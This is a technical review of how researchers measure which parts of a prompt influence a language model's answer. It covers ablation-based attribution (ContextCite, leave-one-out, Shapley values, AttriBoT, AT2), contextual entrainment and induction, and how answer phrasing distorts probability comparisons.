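A linear fit over all four subsets does better. When the first sentence is present, the log odds are 2.2 with or without the second. When the first is absent, they are 2.2 with the second and −2.2 without it, an average of zero. The first sentence therefore gets a weight of 2.2, and by symmetry so does the second. (The lasso penalty would shrink both weights slightly.) Together the sentences raise the log odds by 4.4, and the fit divides this equally between them.

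Now suppose the two sentences are "The meeting is at the head office" and "The head office is in Paris." The response has a probability of 0.9 with both sentences and 0.1 otherwise. Deleting either one lowers the log odds by 4.4, so the leave-one-out scores add up to twice the total effect. The linear fit again gives each sentence 2.2, because the average log odds are zero when the sentence is present and −2.2 when it is absent.

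| Effect in log odds | Either sentence is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one sentence from the full context | 0 | 4.4 |
| Adding one sentence to an empty context | 4.4 | 0 |
| Weight of each sentence in the linear fit | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Interaction between the sentences | −4.4 | 4.4 |

ContextCite's scores therefore don't show whether two sentences repeat each other or depend on each other. The four probabilities differ between these cases, but a formula that only adds up separate contributions can't represent the difference. When the sentences repeat each other, the fitted formula predicts a probability of 0.25 with neither sentence, 0.75 with one and 0.96 with both, all of which are wrong.

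The interaction in the last row is the log odds with both sentences, minus the log odds with each alone, plus the log odds with neither. A researcher could add such a term for every pair, but 98 sentences make 4,753 pairs. It takes less computation to pick a few high-scoring sentences, delete each one from the full context, and also test each one alone.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking the linear formula by computing the LDS on subsets held out from the fit. This is sensible, but it may not reveal an interaction. In both columns of the table, the LDS over the four subsets is 0.82, because the formula puts the subsets in mostly the right order even though its predicted probabilities are wrong.

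Answering a real question often requires information from several sentences. One test question asked which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the album's release date scored 7.96 and the list of bands the artist had worked with scored 5.17. Readers can guess that the answer required both facts, but they can't tell that from the scores.

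Repetition becomes a bigger problem as the number of copies grows. With ten copies of the sentence about Paris, a random subset has a 1 in 1,024 chance of omitting all ten, so most sets of 32 subsets would not show the sentence's effect. Even a fit over every possible subset would give each copy a weight of only about 0.009. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their linear assumption may fail when many sources contain the same information.

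Shapley values handle this case better. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. A sentence's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over every possible order of adding the sentences to the context. Each of ten copies has a one in ten chance of coming first and raising the log odds by 4.4, so each gets 0.44, and the scores add up to the full effect. With two sentences, the Shapley values equal the linear weights, so they can't distinguish the two columns of the table either.

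Exact Shapley values require far too many runs for a long document. Kernel SHAP estimates them with a regression that gives more weight to subsets containing almost all or almost none of the sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that removing its top-ranked sentences lowered the log-probability less than removing ContextCite's, especially when there were few subsets. However, this test measures how well a method finds influential sentences, whereas the main attraction of Shapley values is how they divide credit among sentences.

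Trinh and colleagues measure redundancy more directly by testing separately whether a source is sufficient and whether it is necessary. They gave models multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with six passages, which they ranked using TracLLM, a method that combines a search with leave-one-out scores. Given only the top-ranked passage, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered 86% of the accuracy it gained from the full context. Removing that passage from the full context lost only 25% of the gain. The other passages evidently supplied much of the same help, which is unsurprising because the researchers had selected all six for relevance to the question and its answer.

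### Reducing the cost

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates leave-one-out scores with several shortcuts. The simplest is caching, which stores internal computations and reuses them. If two prompts have the same first 49 sentences, the model only has to process those sentences once. Caching saves about half of the arithmetic and leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding errors.

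Another shortcut is to delete whole paragraphs first and test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. In HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several documents, the effect of deleting a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. This suggests that sentences within a HotpotQA paragraph seldom repeated each other. If they did, deleting the paragraph would have a large effect, but deleting any one of the repeated sentences would not.

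The largest saving comes from using a small model to score the large model's response. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model still correlated at 0.88. Combining the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times as fast. However, the small model may need a document for a fact that the large model can produce without it, so its scores could overstate the document's influence on the large model.

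Attribution with Attention (AT2), from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, moves the cost of ablation into a single round of training. Averaging the weights that attention heads give to earlier positions produces unreliable scores, because some heads are much more informative than others. AT2 instead learns a coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head $h$, and scores a source by a weighted sum:

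$$\text{score}_i = \sum_h \theta_h \, \text{attention}_h(s_i)$$

The researchers fit the coefficients to the effects of real ablations, using 2,000 examples with 32 random subsets each. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite would use for 2,000 responses. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one run. AT2 performed about as well as separate linear fits with many subsets, even for a Phi model on which average attention failed.

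In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) present a newer method that has a mathematical guarantee. They give each passage a removal level from zero (fully present) to one (fully removed). They change all the levels slightly in random directions, measure how the log probability responds, and extrapolate to estimate the effect of removing each passage completely. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of passages.

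The guarantee requires stability, a condition on how quickly the more complicated effects of turning the dials shrink. Liaw and colleagues checked for signs of it in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using a single prompt of 12 short passages. They scored the passage containing the answer separately, by removing it. The effects shrank as required, but the researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and note that deleting each of the 12 passages in turn might have been faster. Even perfect estimates would be leave-one-out scores, so a passage would still score zero if another passage repeated the same fact.

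### Deletion, replacement and unnatural prompts

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the sentences around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. If the response says that Charlie visits San Francisco, the middle sentence gets credit for identifying the visitor as well as for its information about New York. Deleting the definition of a term that later sentences use causes a similar problem.

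Replacing the sentence avoids some of these gaps, but the replacement also affects the score. Deleting the notice about the annual meeting lowered the log probability of "Paris" by 3.9 nats. Replacing it with a notice that gives the location as Lyon might lower the probability from 0.97 to 0.001, for a score of 6.9 nats. The extra 3 nats come from the evidence for Lyon. A placebo context, which matches the original in length and format but leaves out the information, is a more neutral substitute.

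Replacing text can also reveal a dependence that deleting it misses, as with the document about the French capital. But this dependence doesn't prove that the original answer required the text. If two notices both say Paris and a researcher changes one to say Lyon, the probability of "Paris" might fall to 0.5 only because the notices now conflict.

AT2 removes a source by blocking attention to it, so the text stays in the input but the model can't take information from it. Liaw and colleagues also reduce attention, but gradually. They note that researchers have not agreed on how to partially remove a piece of context, which matters for their method because some ways of doing so may be unstable.

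More generally, ablated prompts are unlike the text that models normally process. An article with half its sentences missing jumps between subjects, and blocking attention creates conditions that may never have occurred in training. A response could become less probable because the prompt is strange, even if the model did not use the missing information.

ContextCite can partly avoid this problem because each weight compares subsets that contain a sentence with subsets that don't, and both groups are missing about half of the other sentences. If disjointed text lowers the probability of the response by a similar amount in both groups, the effect mostly cancels. But the weight still describes the sentence's average effect in a fragmented article, which may differ from its effect in the complete one. Leave-one-out changes the prompt much less, so the problem is smaller, but it can't detect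 the use of a fact that another sentence repeats. Researchers who use both methods can check whether a sentence matters only when much of the surrounding text is missing.

### A source that caused a statement may not support it

A source may be cited because it caused the model to make a statement or because it supports the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, using terms from Worledge and others, call the first contributive attribution and the second corroborative attribution. Ablation measures only contributive attribution.

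A source can cause a statement without supporting it. If a sentence in a report says that profits fell by 10% and the model misreads this as a rise, deleting the sentence would make the false claim less likely, so the sentence should get a high score even though it contradicts the response. Conversely, the document about the French capital supports the answer but scores close to zero.

Trinh and colleagues tested this second case by fine-tuning models on some of the documents that later appeared in their prompts. Fine-tuning lowered the scores from the three methods that use the probability of the response. The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had already learned from, but their best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

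They consider the lower scores unfaithful, arguing that a passage that supports an answer still contributes when the model also knows the fact. This criticism of ablation seems too strong. If the model would have given the same answer without the passage, a low score correctly measures the effect of removing it. But it would be a mistake to discard the passage as irrelevant, because a reader may need it to check the answer.

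A low score also doesn't show that the model got the answer from memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models (2026)* trained classifiers to tell whether an answer came from the context or from training. When either source was enough to produce the answer, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. Their performance fell when the answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage, so the percentage may partly reflect matching words. The result is still a reason not to assume that an answer came from memory whenever deletion has no effect.

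Tests of cause and support can be more useful when combined. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to find the sentences that led a model to its answer, then asked the same model whether those sentences supported it. On two question-answering datasets, this separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than asking the model whether the whole context supported the answer.

### Testing ablation with more ablation

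The top-$k$ drop and the LDS both measure the effect of deleting sentences, which is also how ContextCite and leave-one-out produce their scores. For $k=1$, exact leave-one-out does best by definition, because its top-scoring sentence is the one whose deletion causes the largest drop. The LDS favours ContextCite, which fits its weights to the same kind of random subsets that the LDS uses. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel instead judge methods by how well they recover the top leave-one-out sentences, which favours approximations to leave-one-out.

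Trinh and colleagues make this criticism, and their results show that which method looks better can depend on the test. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on TyDi QA, deleting AttriBoT's top sentence lowered the log probability by 99.75 nats, compared with 61.66 for ContextCite's, but ContextCite had the slightly higher LDS, 0.96 to 0.94. With Llama 3 8B, ContextCite also had the larger single-sentence drop, 64.23 nats to 38.94. Exact leave-one-out scoring on the same sentences and responses would always rank the sentence with the largest drop first, so either AttriBoT's shortcuts lost a lot of accuracy or the methods ran under different conditions.

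These tests are only partly circular. The LDS uses new subsets, and a method can fail to predict the results for them, as average attention did for Phi. But if deleting text changes what a pronoun refers to, the resulting error affects both the scores and the test, so reproducing it improves a method's result.

Planted instructions are better evidence because the researchers know what caused the response. Improved answers also provide some independent support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's answers improved on both HotpotQA and a set of real Google searches when they kept only ContextCite's top sentences and asked the question again. They suggest that the model had often found the right sentences the first time but misread them among the distractions.

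## Does a rise in probability show that the content was used, or only that the words were seen?

A sentence in the prompt may raise an answer's probability through its meaning or only through the words it contains. The words alone can have a large effect because language models tend to favour tokens that appear in the prompt, whether or not they are relevant. This tendency is called contextual entrainment.

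*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) named this tendency. In one of its examples, Llama 3.1 8B correctly completes "Greece is located on the continent of" when nothing comes before it. Putting the single word "Asia" in front makes "Asia" a more probable completion. The added word influences the model, but this is not evidence that the model used any information, because "Asia" alone makes no claim about Greece.

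### Entrainment and induction

Researchers already knew of a related kind of copying called induction. If one token follows another in a prompt and the first token appears again, the model gives a high probability to the token that followed it before. Niu and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which a prompt contains the meaningless string "Category 40 ids node struction". When "Category 40 ids node" appears again, the most probable next token is "struction".

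Induction depends on a cue, the repeated beginning of a sequence, but entrainment happens without one, as in the "Asia" example. Niu and colleagues also found that the strength of entrainment depends partly on the meaning of the context, whereas induction works about as well on nonsense as on ordinary text.

Many experiments on influence trigger both induction and entrainment. If a prompt contains "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" and ends with "The capital of Slovenia is", the model could produce "Oz" by induction alone. Ending with "Which city is Slovenia's seat of government?" instead removes most of the repeated wording and so weakens the cue for induction, but "Oz" is still in the prompt, and entrainment can still raise its probability.

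### How large is the effect?

Niu and colleagues took facts from 15 relations, such as countries and their capitals or fruits and their colours, and put different contexts before a question about each fact. They recorded the logit and the probability of a distracting token, which appeared in the context but did not answer the question. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B, with example contexts for the question "What color are mangoes on the inside?"

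| Type of context | Example | Logit of the distracting token | Probability of the distracting token | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.0048 → 0.03 | 0.39 → 0.47 |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.00008 → 0.0025 | 0.38 → 0.35 |
| Random token | Promotion | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.0003 → 0.0035 | 0.38 → 0.34 |

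The pattern was the same in all five models tested, from GPT-2 XL to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Irrelevant and random contexts made the distracting tokens between 10 and 100 times as probable on average. Related contexts made them only four to eight times as probable, but the tokens there were more probable to begin with.

A factor of 10 to 100 is a shift of 2.3 to 4.6 nats. In the invented example from the first section, the notice about the annual meeting raised the log probability of "Paris" by 3.9 nats, which is within this range. The shift could therefore come from the model using the notice's content or only from "Paris" appearing in the prompt. The final probability is more informative here. After an irrelevant context, the distracting token still had an average probability of only 0.0025, so the model would rarely have given it as the answer. A token that was already a plausible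 answer could become the model's answer after a much smaller increase.

Related contexts also made the correct answer more likely, and Niu and colleagues suggest that they can clarify an ambiguous question. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama 3.1 8B tends to continue with words such as "love" or "football". After a sentence about the language of Russia, "Spanish" becomes the top completion. But the topic of the added sentence may not be the reason, because across all the language questions, related and irrelevant contexts both raised the correct answer's probability from 0.23 to 0.56. A single random token lowered it slightly. Perhaps any plain statement of fact makes a factual completion more likely than a poetic one, which would be a third kind of influence, separate from copying and use of the content.

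In the counterfactual condition, the context was false but still about a different subject from the question, such as "On the inside, bananas are green" before the question about mangoes. These false statements raised the probability of their distracting token more than true ones did. This suggests that entrainment depends on more than which tokens are present. But it doesn't show that the model used the claim to answer the question, since the colour of bananas has no bearing on the colour of mangoes.

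### Switching off attention heads

Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible for entrainment in Llama 3.1 8B. They switched a head off by setting its output to zero. The model has 1,024 heads, too many to try every combination, so they gave each head an adjustable switch and used gradient descent, the method also used to train language models, to find a good setting. The search favoured settings that switched off few heads and left a large gap between the logits of the correct and distracting tokens.

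For capital cities, the search selected 36 heads. In the original model, adding a distracting context raised the distracting token's logit from 8.75 to 12.99 and its average rank among all possible next tokens from about 1,757th to 38th. With the 36 heads turned off, the logit rose only from 7.87 to 8.01, and the average rank with the context was about 1,290th. The correct answer stayed in first place throughout. This is good causal evidence because Niu and colleagues changed the heads directly and measured the result on questions they had not used in the search.

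The heads do more than repeat words from the prompt. In one example, the context was "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and the question was about the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were the second and fourth most likely answers, and turning the heads off dropped them to 53rd and 68th. "Berlin" wasn't in the context, so the model must have reached it by association, probably from "Germany".

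The 36 heads also should not be taken as the only place in the model where entrainment happens. The search found a different set for each relation, from 30 heads for languages to 110 for companies and their products. When Niu and colleagues ran it five more times for capital cities, the sets contained between 60 and 96 heads. Any two of these sets shared 32 to 55% of their combined heads, well above the 3 to 5% expected by chance, but the search can evidently succeed with several different sets.

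Switching off the heads for capital cities had little effect on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation, but none of these tasks requires the model to find an answer in a document. If the same heads also carry facts from a document to the answer, as they may, switching them off would suppress legitimate use of the context as well as entrainment.

### Whole sentences and free answers

Liu and Chu extended the study of entrainment to whole sentences, using 26 models. They put a statement in the prompt and measured how much more probable it became as a response. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, the increase averaged 2.11 nats per token when the statement was true but about another subject. At that rate, a six-token sentence would gain 12.7 nats, making it about 300,000 times as probable as before. False statements such as "Tokyo is part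 of France" also became more probable as responses to a question about Tokyo.

Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely. The base Llama model's accuracy was 79.4% without context. It fell to 44.7% after a true statement about a different subject and to 22.4% after a false statement about the subject of the question. The accuracy of the version trained to follow instructions fell less, from 79.2% to 73.0% and 55.3% respectively.

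The larger fall, after the claim that Tokyo is part of France, is harder to interpret. A model that accepted the claim would answer "France", which would be use of the content even though it is scored as an error, but a model that only copied the word would give the same answer. The fall to 44.7% after "Paris is part of France" is better evidence of distraction, because no sensible use of that statement leads to a wrong answer about Tokyo. The false statement doesn't cause the larger fall in every model. The base version of Gemma 2 9B fell from 57.0% to 7.6% after a true statement about another subject, but only to 29.3% after a false one about the right subject.

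Entrainment doesn't seem to explain all of the lost accuracy. Liu and Chu used a method similar to that of Niu and colleagues to choose which attention heads to switch off in six models. Switching off a separate set for each relation cut average entrainment from 2.02 nats per token to 0.05. With the heads on, a true but irrelevant statement lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, from 77.5% to 60.7%. With them off, it still lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, from 70.7% to 62.1%. That is about half the original drop, although almost no entrainment remained.

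For each model, Liu and Chu also identified shared heads, which the search had switched off for at least half of the relations. These were only 2 to 4% of all heads. Switching them off roughly halved entrainment and raised accuracy with the irrelevant statement by 3.8 points on average. It lowered accuracy without context by 2.3 points, compared with 4.1 points for random sets of the same size.

In a separate test on opinions, models were given a view on one issue and asked about another. For example, a statement about not wanting immigrants as neighbours came before a question about the importance of family. Answers that were closer to the supportive view without context stayed that way in 82.1% of cases after a supportive statement on the other issue and in 73.4% after an opposing one. Repeating words from the context doesn't obviously explain this difference, since the issues were different,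 but supportive statements may share a similar tone and phrasing.

### Does entrainment decrease in larger models?

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that the answer depends on the context. They measured the change in the distracting token's logit rather than its log probability in nats. Adding one to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any token with an unchanged logit by about 2.7. The table shows the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested, which have 410 million and 12 billion parameters.

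| Context before "The capital of Germany is" | Logit increase, smallest model | Logit increase, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Related: "The capital of France is Paris." | 4.78 | 3.69 |
| Irrelevant: "Dolphins are mammals." | 2.09 | 2.72 |
| Random token: "Telescope." | 1.68 | 2.78 |

Cerebras-GPT, another open model family, showed the same trends. As model size grew from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the increase fell from 9.69 to 2.30 for counterfactual contexts and rose from 0.82 to 1.97 for random tokens. Kukreja and colleagues fitted power laws to these trends. In the Pythia fits, doubling the number of parameters lowers counterfactual entrainment by about 16% and raises random-token entrainment by about 11%.

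Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the context and at suppressing claims that conflict with what they learned in training. A random token makes no claim to suppress, so only the copying would affect it. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it by examining the models' internals.

Their counterfactual condition also differs from that of Niu and colleagues because the false statement is about the subject of the question and repeats the question's wording almost exactly. Entrainment, induction and genuine use of the statement would all raise the probability of "Munich". A smaller increase in larger models could therefore mean that they copy less, or that they rely less on the content of the context when it contradicts their training. The second could be a disadvantage for someone who wants answers based on a supplied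 document.

The increase is also smaller in the largest models partly because they start from a higher logit. In Pythia, the false answer's logit without any context was 0.8 higher in the largest model than in the smallest, which accounts for over a quarter of the drop in the increase. In Cerebras-GPT, the higher starting point accounts for about a third. The logit with the context also went down in both families, so the trend is real, but the increases make it look steeper than it is.

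Liu and Chu also found that sentence-level entrainment fell as models grew for true statements about another subject. But for false statements about the subject of the question, it rose slightly with size, the opposite of what Kukreja and colleagues found.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Kukreja and colleagues looked only at the token that made the statement false. Liu and Chu averaged over the whole sentence, and most of the tokens in "Tokyo is part of France" would be the same in a true statement. If copying made those tokens slightly more likely, the average could hide a fall in the probability of "France". The models also differed, as Liu and Chu's comparison covered 20 models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters, most of them much newer than Pythia.

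Liu and Chu did not test random tokens, so their study neither supports nor contradicts the finding that larger models copy them more. The results of Niu and colleagues support it a little. Between the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the logit increase rose from 1.89 to 3.91 for random tokens and from 3.05 to 3.84 for irrelevant contexts, and fell from 4.10 to 3.63 for related ones. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but all three changes match those in Pythia.

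Context may also influence larger models more even when they don't repeat it. Liu and Chu found that an opinion in the prompt raised the probability of differently worded opinions on other issues, and that this effect grew with model size in every model family they tested. They think larger models are better at picking up the topic or style of the context. A researcher who tested only for copied words would miss this effect.

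### Keeping the words and changing the message

The most direct way to separate the effect of the content from the effect of the words is to rearrange the same words so that they mean something else. Suppose a prompt says "Anna sold the house to Ben" and asks who owns the house now. If the model gives "Ben" the higher probability, the researcher can change the sentence to "Ben sold the house to Anna". Both names are in both prompts, so entrainment from their presence should be about the same, but the correct answer is now "Anna".

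The new owner's name comes last in both sentences, so a model that favoured the most recent name would also pass. Adding two sentences with "bought" solves this problem. The values below are invented and give $r$, the log probability of "Ben" minus that of "Anna".

| Sentence in the prompt | New owner | $r$ if only the last name matters | $r$ if only the message matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna sold the house to Ben. | Ben | 1 | 3 |
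| Ben sold the house to Anna. | Anna | −1 | −3 |
| Ben bought the house from Anna. | Ben | −1 | 3 |
| Anna bought the house from Ben. | Anna | 1 | −3 |

The effect of the message is the average of $r$ over the sentences in which Ben is the new owner, minus its average over those in which Anna is:

$$\text{message effect} = \bar{r}_{\text{Ben owns}} - \bar{r}_{\text{Anna owns}}$$

This is zero for the model that favours the last name and 6 nats for the model that uses the message. If we had used only the two "sold" sentences, the model that favours the last name would have scored 2 nats. The subtraction also removes any general preference for one of the names, if that preference adds the same amount to $r$ in all four cases.

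Negation works similarly. The notice that the annual meeting is in Paris raised the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.97. Suppose a notice that the meeting is *not* in Paris raises it from 0.02 to 0.10. This 1.6-nat increase is in the wrong direction, since a model that used the notice correctly should make "Paris" less likely. But the log probability is still 2.3 nats lower than with the first notice, so the word "not" had an effect. If both notices had raised "Paris" equally, the model would have failed to use the negation, but it might still have used the rest of the sentence and misread it.

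Researchers can also shuffle the words. "Ben house the to sold Anna" contains the same words as the original sentence but doesn't say who sold the house to whom. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* subtracts the benefit of shuffled context from that of real context, and tests this method on artificial sequences of tokens with no meaningful order. Longer contexts still lowered perplexity on these sequences, at a rate comparable to that for natural text. The original and shuffled orders gave nearly the same benefit, which is the correct result when order carries no meaning. Comparing only long and short contexts would have shown a benefit even though the text contained no message.

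Comparing against a shuffled version can underestimate or overestimate how much the model used the content. The words "Paris", "meeting" and "annual" may convey the main point of a notice in any order, so subtracting the shuffled version's effect can remove some genuine use of the content. Shuffling also destroys repeated sequences, so copying by induction can look like an effect of meaning. A single shuffle may happen to preserve an informative phrase, and averaging over several reduces this problem.

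A random context goes further by replacing the words themselves. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, gave translation systems either the five preceding sentences and their translations or a similar number of random tokens. One system read the context and the current sentence as a single text. Random tokens made its translations worse and lowered the probability of the reference translations, so the real context had evidently helped. Another system, which processed the context separately, had the best score for overlap with human translations but performed about the same with real and random context, so its score was not evidence that it used the preceding sentences.

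Mohammed and Niculae also estimated how much each input word contributed to the German translation of "it", which depends on an earlier noun. In the system that read everything as one text, the context accounted for 78% of the total contribution and the earlier noun for 2.9%. In a system trained only on single sentences, the context accounted for more, 90%, but the noun for only 1.7%, and translations got much worse when the system received context. The context as a whole can therefore have a large influence even when a system makes poor use of the part that matters.

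Random tokens usually don't include the answer, so entrainment could still explain why a model does better with the real context. A stricter control for the meeting notice would be a string of random words that includes "Paris". Its format would still differ from a real notice's, and format alone can affect an answer.

### Keeping the message and removing the answer word

The opposite approach is to give the model the information without the answer token. A notice could say that the meeting is in the French capital. If "Paris" becomes much more likely, entrainment by that word can't be the cause, because the notice doesn't contain it.

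Association could still explain the rise. The false statement about Germany's capital made "Berlin" a likely answer to a question about Nigeria, and "the French capital" could raise "Paris" in the same way, whatever the notice said about it. The paraphrase should therefore be compared with a second notice, such as one saying that the meeting has moved from the French capital to the Spanish one. A model that used the message would favour "Paris" after the first notice and "Madrid" after the second. A third notice with the two capitals reversed would control for their order.

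Filtering out copied text is a cruder version of this control. Li, Guo and Kumar (2022), in *Decoupled Context Processing for Context Augmented Language Modeling*, trained a model that retrieves passages from a large database to help it predict web text. Web pages often repeat each other, so a retrieved passage sometimes contained the text the model had to predict. The model could then copy that text with near-minimum perplexity, which would have inflated the measured benefit of retrieval. Li and colleagues removed every example in which the passage and the target shared more than eight consecutive tokens, about 15% of their test examples.

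This removes long copied passages but not entrainment, which a single shared word can cause. Word overlap was also central to how Li and colleagues chose passages. They wanted the passages that most increased the log probability of the target, but computing the increase for every passage would have taken too long, so they estimated it from which of the target's tokens appeared in the passage. They gave more weight to tokens that typically gained more from appearing there. The estimate would be low for a passage that implied the right continuation in different words.

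The strictest control uses a question whose answer the model has to infer. For example, a prompt might say "The meeting was due on Tuesday. The chair has postponed it by two days" and ask for the new day. The prompt doesn't contain "Thursday", but the word's probability might rise just because another weekday is mentioned. The researcher therefore also runs a version with "three days" and compares the probabilities of "Thursday" and "Friday" in both. Mentioning a weekday should affect both versions equally. If the model favours "Thursday" after "two" and "Friday" after "three", and does the same with other starting days, copying and loose association are poor explanations. The researcher should invent the meeting so that the model can't know its date from training.

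Failing this test is much weaker evidence than passing it. A model may use both facts and still get the sum wrong, especially if it has to answer immediately. Its probabilities could then favour "Wednesday" or "Friday" even though the postponement had changed its answer. Asking how many days the chair postponed the meeting would show whether the model can retrieve that fact, but the prompt contains the number, so the model could again be copying it.

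## How do answer format and wording distort the comparison?

Even with controls for copying from the prompt, the wording of the response can distort the comparison, because a researcher scores one particular string and the model may phrase the same answer differently. Context can change the answer's phrasing, length, or position in the response, and any of these can change the measured probability while the answer stays the same.

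### Several strings for one answer

Suppose the question is where a firm has its head office, and the context is an email containing the phrase "our NYC headquarters". The probabilities below are invented.

| Answer | Probability without the email | Probability with the email | Log-probability shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 |
| NYC | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| Either of these | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
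| Anything else | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.10 |

The email made the right answer more likely, but mostly it shifted probability from "New York" to the other spelling. A researcher who scored only "New York" would wrongly conclude that the email had made the right answer half as likely. The correct method is to add the probabilities of the two spellings before taking the logarithm. Averaging their separate shifts would give 0.55 nats, more than twice the correct figure.

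Probabilities of different strings can be added only if the strings are mutually exclusive. The probability that a response begins with "New York" already includes "New York City", so adding the longer name would count it twice. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers models choose, avoids this by multiplying by the probability that the answer ends after the number. Without that factor, the score for "1" would include some of the probability of "14".

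Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, gave this problem its name. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.", a rare way of writing the correct answer. Their remedy is to subtract the string's log probability after a short neutral prompt of the same kind:

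$$\text{score}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{\text{neutral}})$$

For the question "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is just "because". On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, comparing against a neutral prompt raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%.

The log-probability shift involves the same kind of subtraction, so a string's general rarity largely cancels out. Holtzman and colleagues also reversed some questions so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each candidate cause. As answers, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log probabilities of about −16 and −20. When either phrase came first, the sentence about the bar closing had a log probability of about −12. Scoring a fixed response removes the competition between candidate answers, but a context can still change which phrasing the model favours, as the email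 did.

Nobody can list every phrasing of an answer, but *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows how to bound the resulting error. The unlisted phrasings together have at most the probability that the listed ones leave over. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 can't change which answer is ahead, even if all of it belongs to synonyms of "puddle".

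The same reasoning sets limits on a shift. If we know only the figures for "New York", the answer as a whole had a probability between 0.60 and 1 without the email and between 0.30 and 1 with it, so the true shift is between −1.20 and 0.51 nats. Including "NYC" narrows the range to −0.11 to 0.36 nats.

Listing the possible answers in the prompt greatly raises their probability. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the answer options had almost no combined probability when the prompt didn't list them and 67% on average when it did, even with the question left out. Adding the question raised the average by only 3 percentage points. With lettered options and one worked example, the combined probability was close to 100% for all six models.

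However, OPT 30B and one of the GPT-3 models were most accurate when the prompt did not list the options. The correction from Holtzman and colleagues also generally made the two strongest models less accurate. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend using lettered options without the correction for models trained to follow instructions. For models trained only to predict text, they recommend applying the correction and leaving the options out of the prompt.

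Acceptable answers also split the probability among themselves. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, found that a small model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", where many other words would also be correct. After "A computer is an", the probability was 0.00003. They raise each token's odds according to how many plausible alternatives it has, and report adjusted values of 0.58 and 0.001. Their formula gives about 0.23 and 0.002 for these inputs, but "airplane" is still far more probable after "is not an". The raw log probabilities already differ by 5.1 nats. A low probability may therefore mean only that there were many good answers, and a context that rules some of them out will raise the probabilities of the rest.

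### Grouping answers by meaning

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, replaced the persuasion score of Du and colleagues, which used next-token probabilities, with a coherent persuasion score based on whole answers. They sample ten answers without the context and ten with it. A second model then groups the answers within each set that mean the same thing. For each group, they average the token distributions that the model produced while writing those answers. The score is the mean KL divergence over every pairing of a group from the first set with a group from the second:

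$$\text{CP} = \frac{1}{R\,U}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{u=1}^{U} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{g_r}, p_{g_u}\big)$$

Here $R$ and $U$ are the numbers of groups without and with the context.

The score was applied to three chat models with about 7 billion parameters. The questions covered facts that nobody had edited on Wikidata, a public database, facts that change over time, and claims that Wikipedia editors dispute. For Llama 2, the average score was 6.87 for unedited facts, 6.59 for changing facts and 5.60 for disputed claims. The model switched to the answer given in the context in 78%, 61% and 64% of cases, respectively. Disputed claims therefore had the lowest average score, even though the context changed the model's answer more often for them than for changing facts. The other two models showed the same mismatch.

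The formula may explain part of this. It weights every group equally, regardless of how many of the ten answers the group contains. If a model gives the same two answers with and without the context, the score is positive because it includes the divergence of each answer from the other. The score can also stay the same when the split between those answers changes from 9–1 to 1–9. Because the score compares distributions over tokens, a switch from "New York" to "NYC" within one group still raises it.

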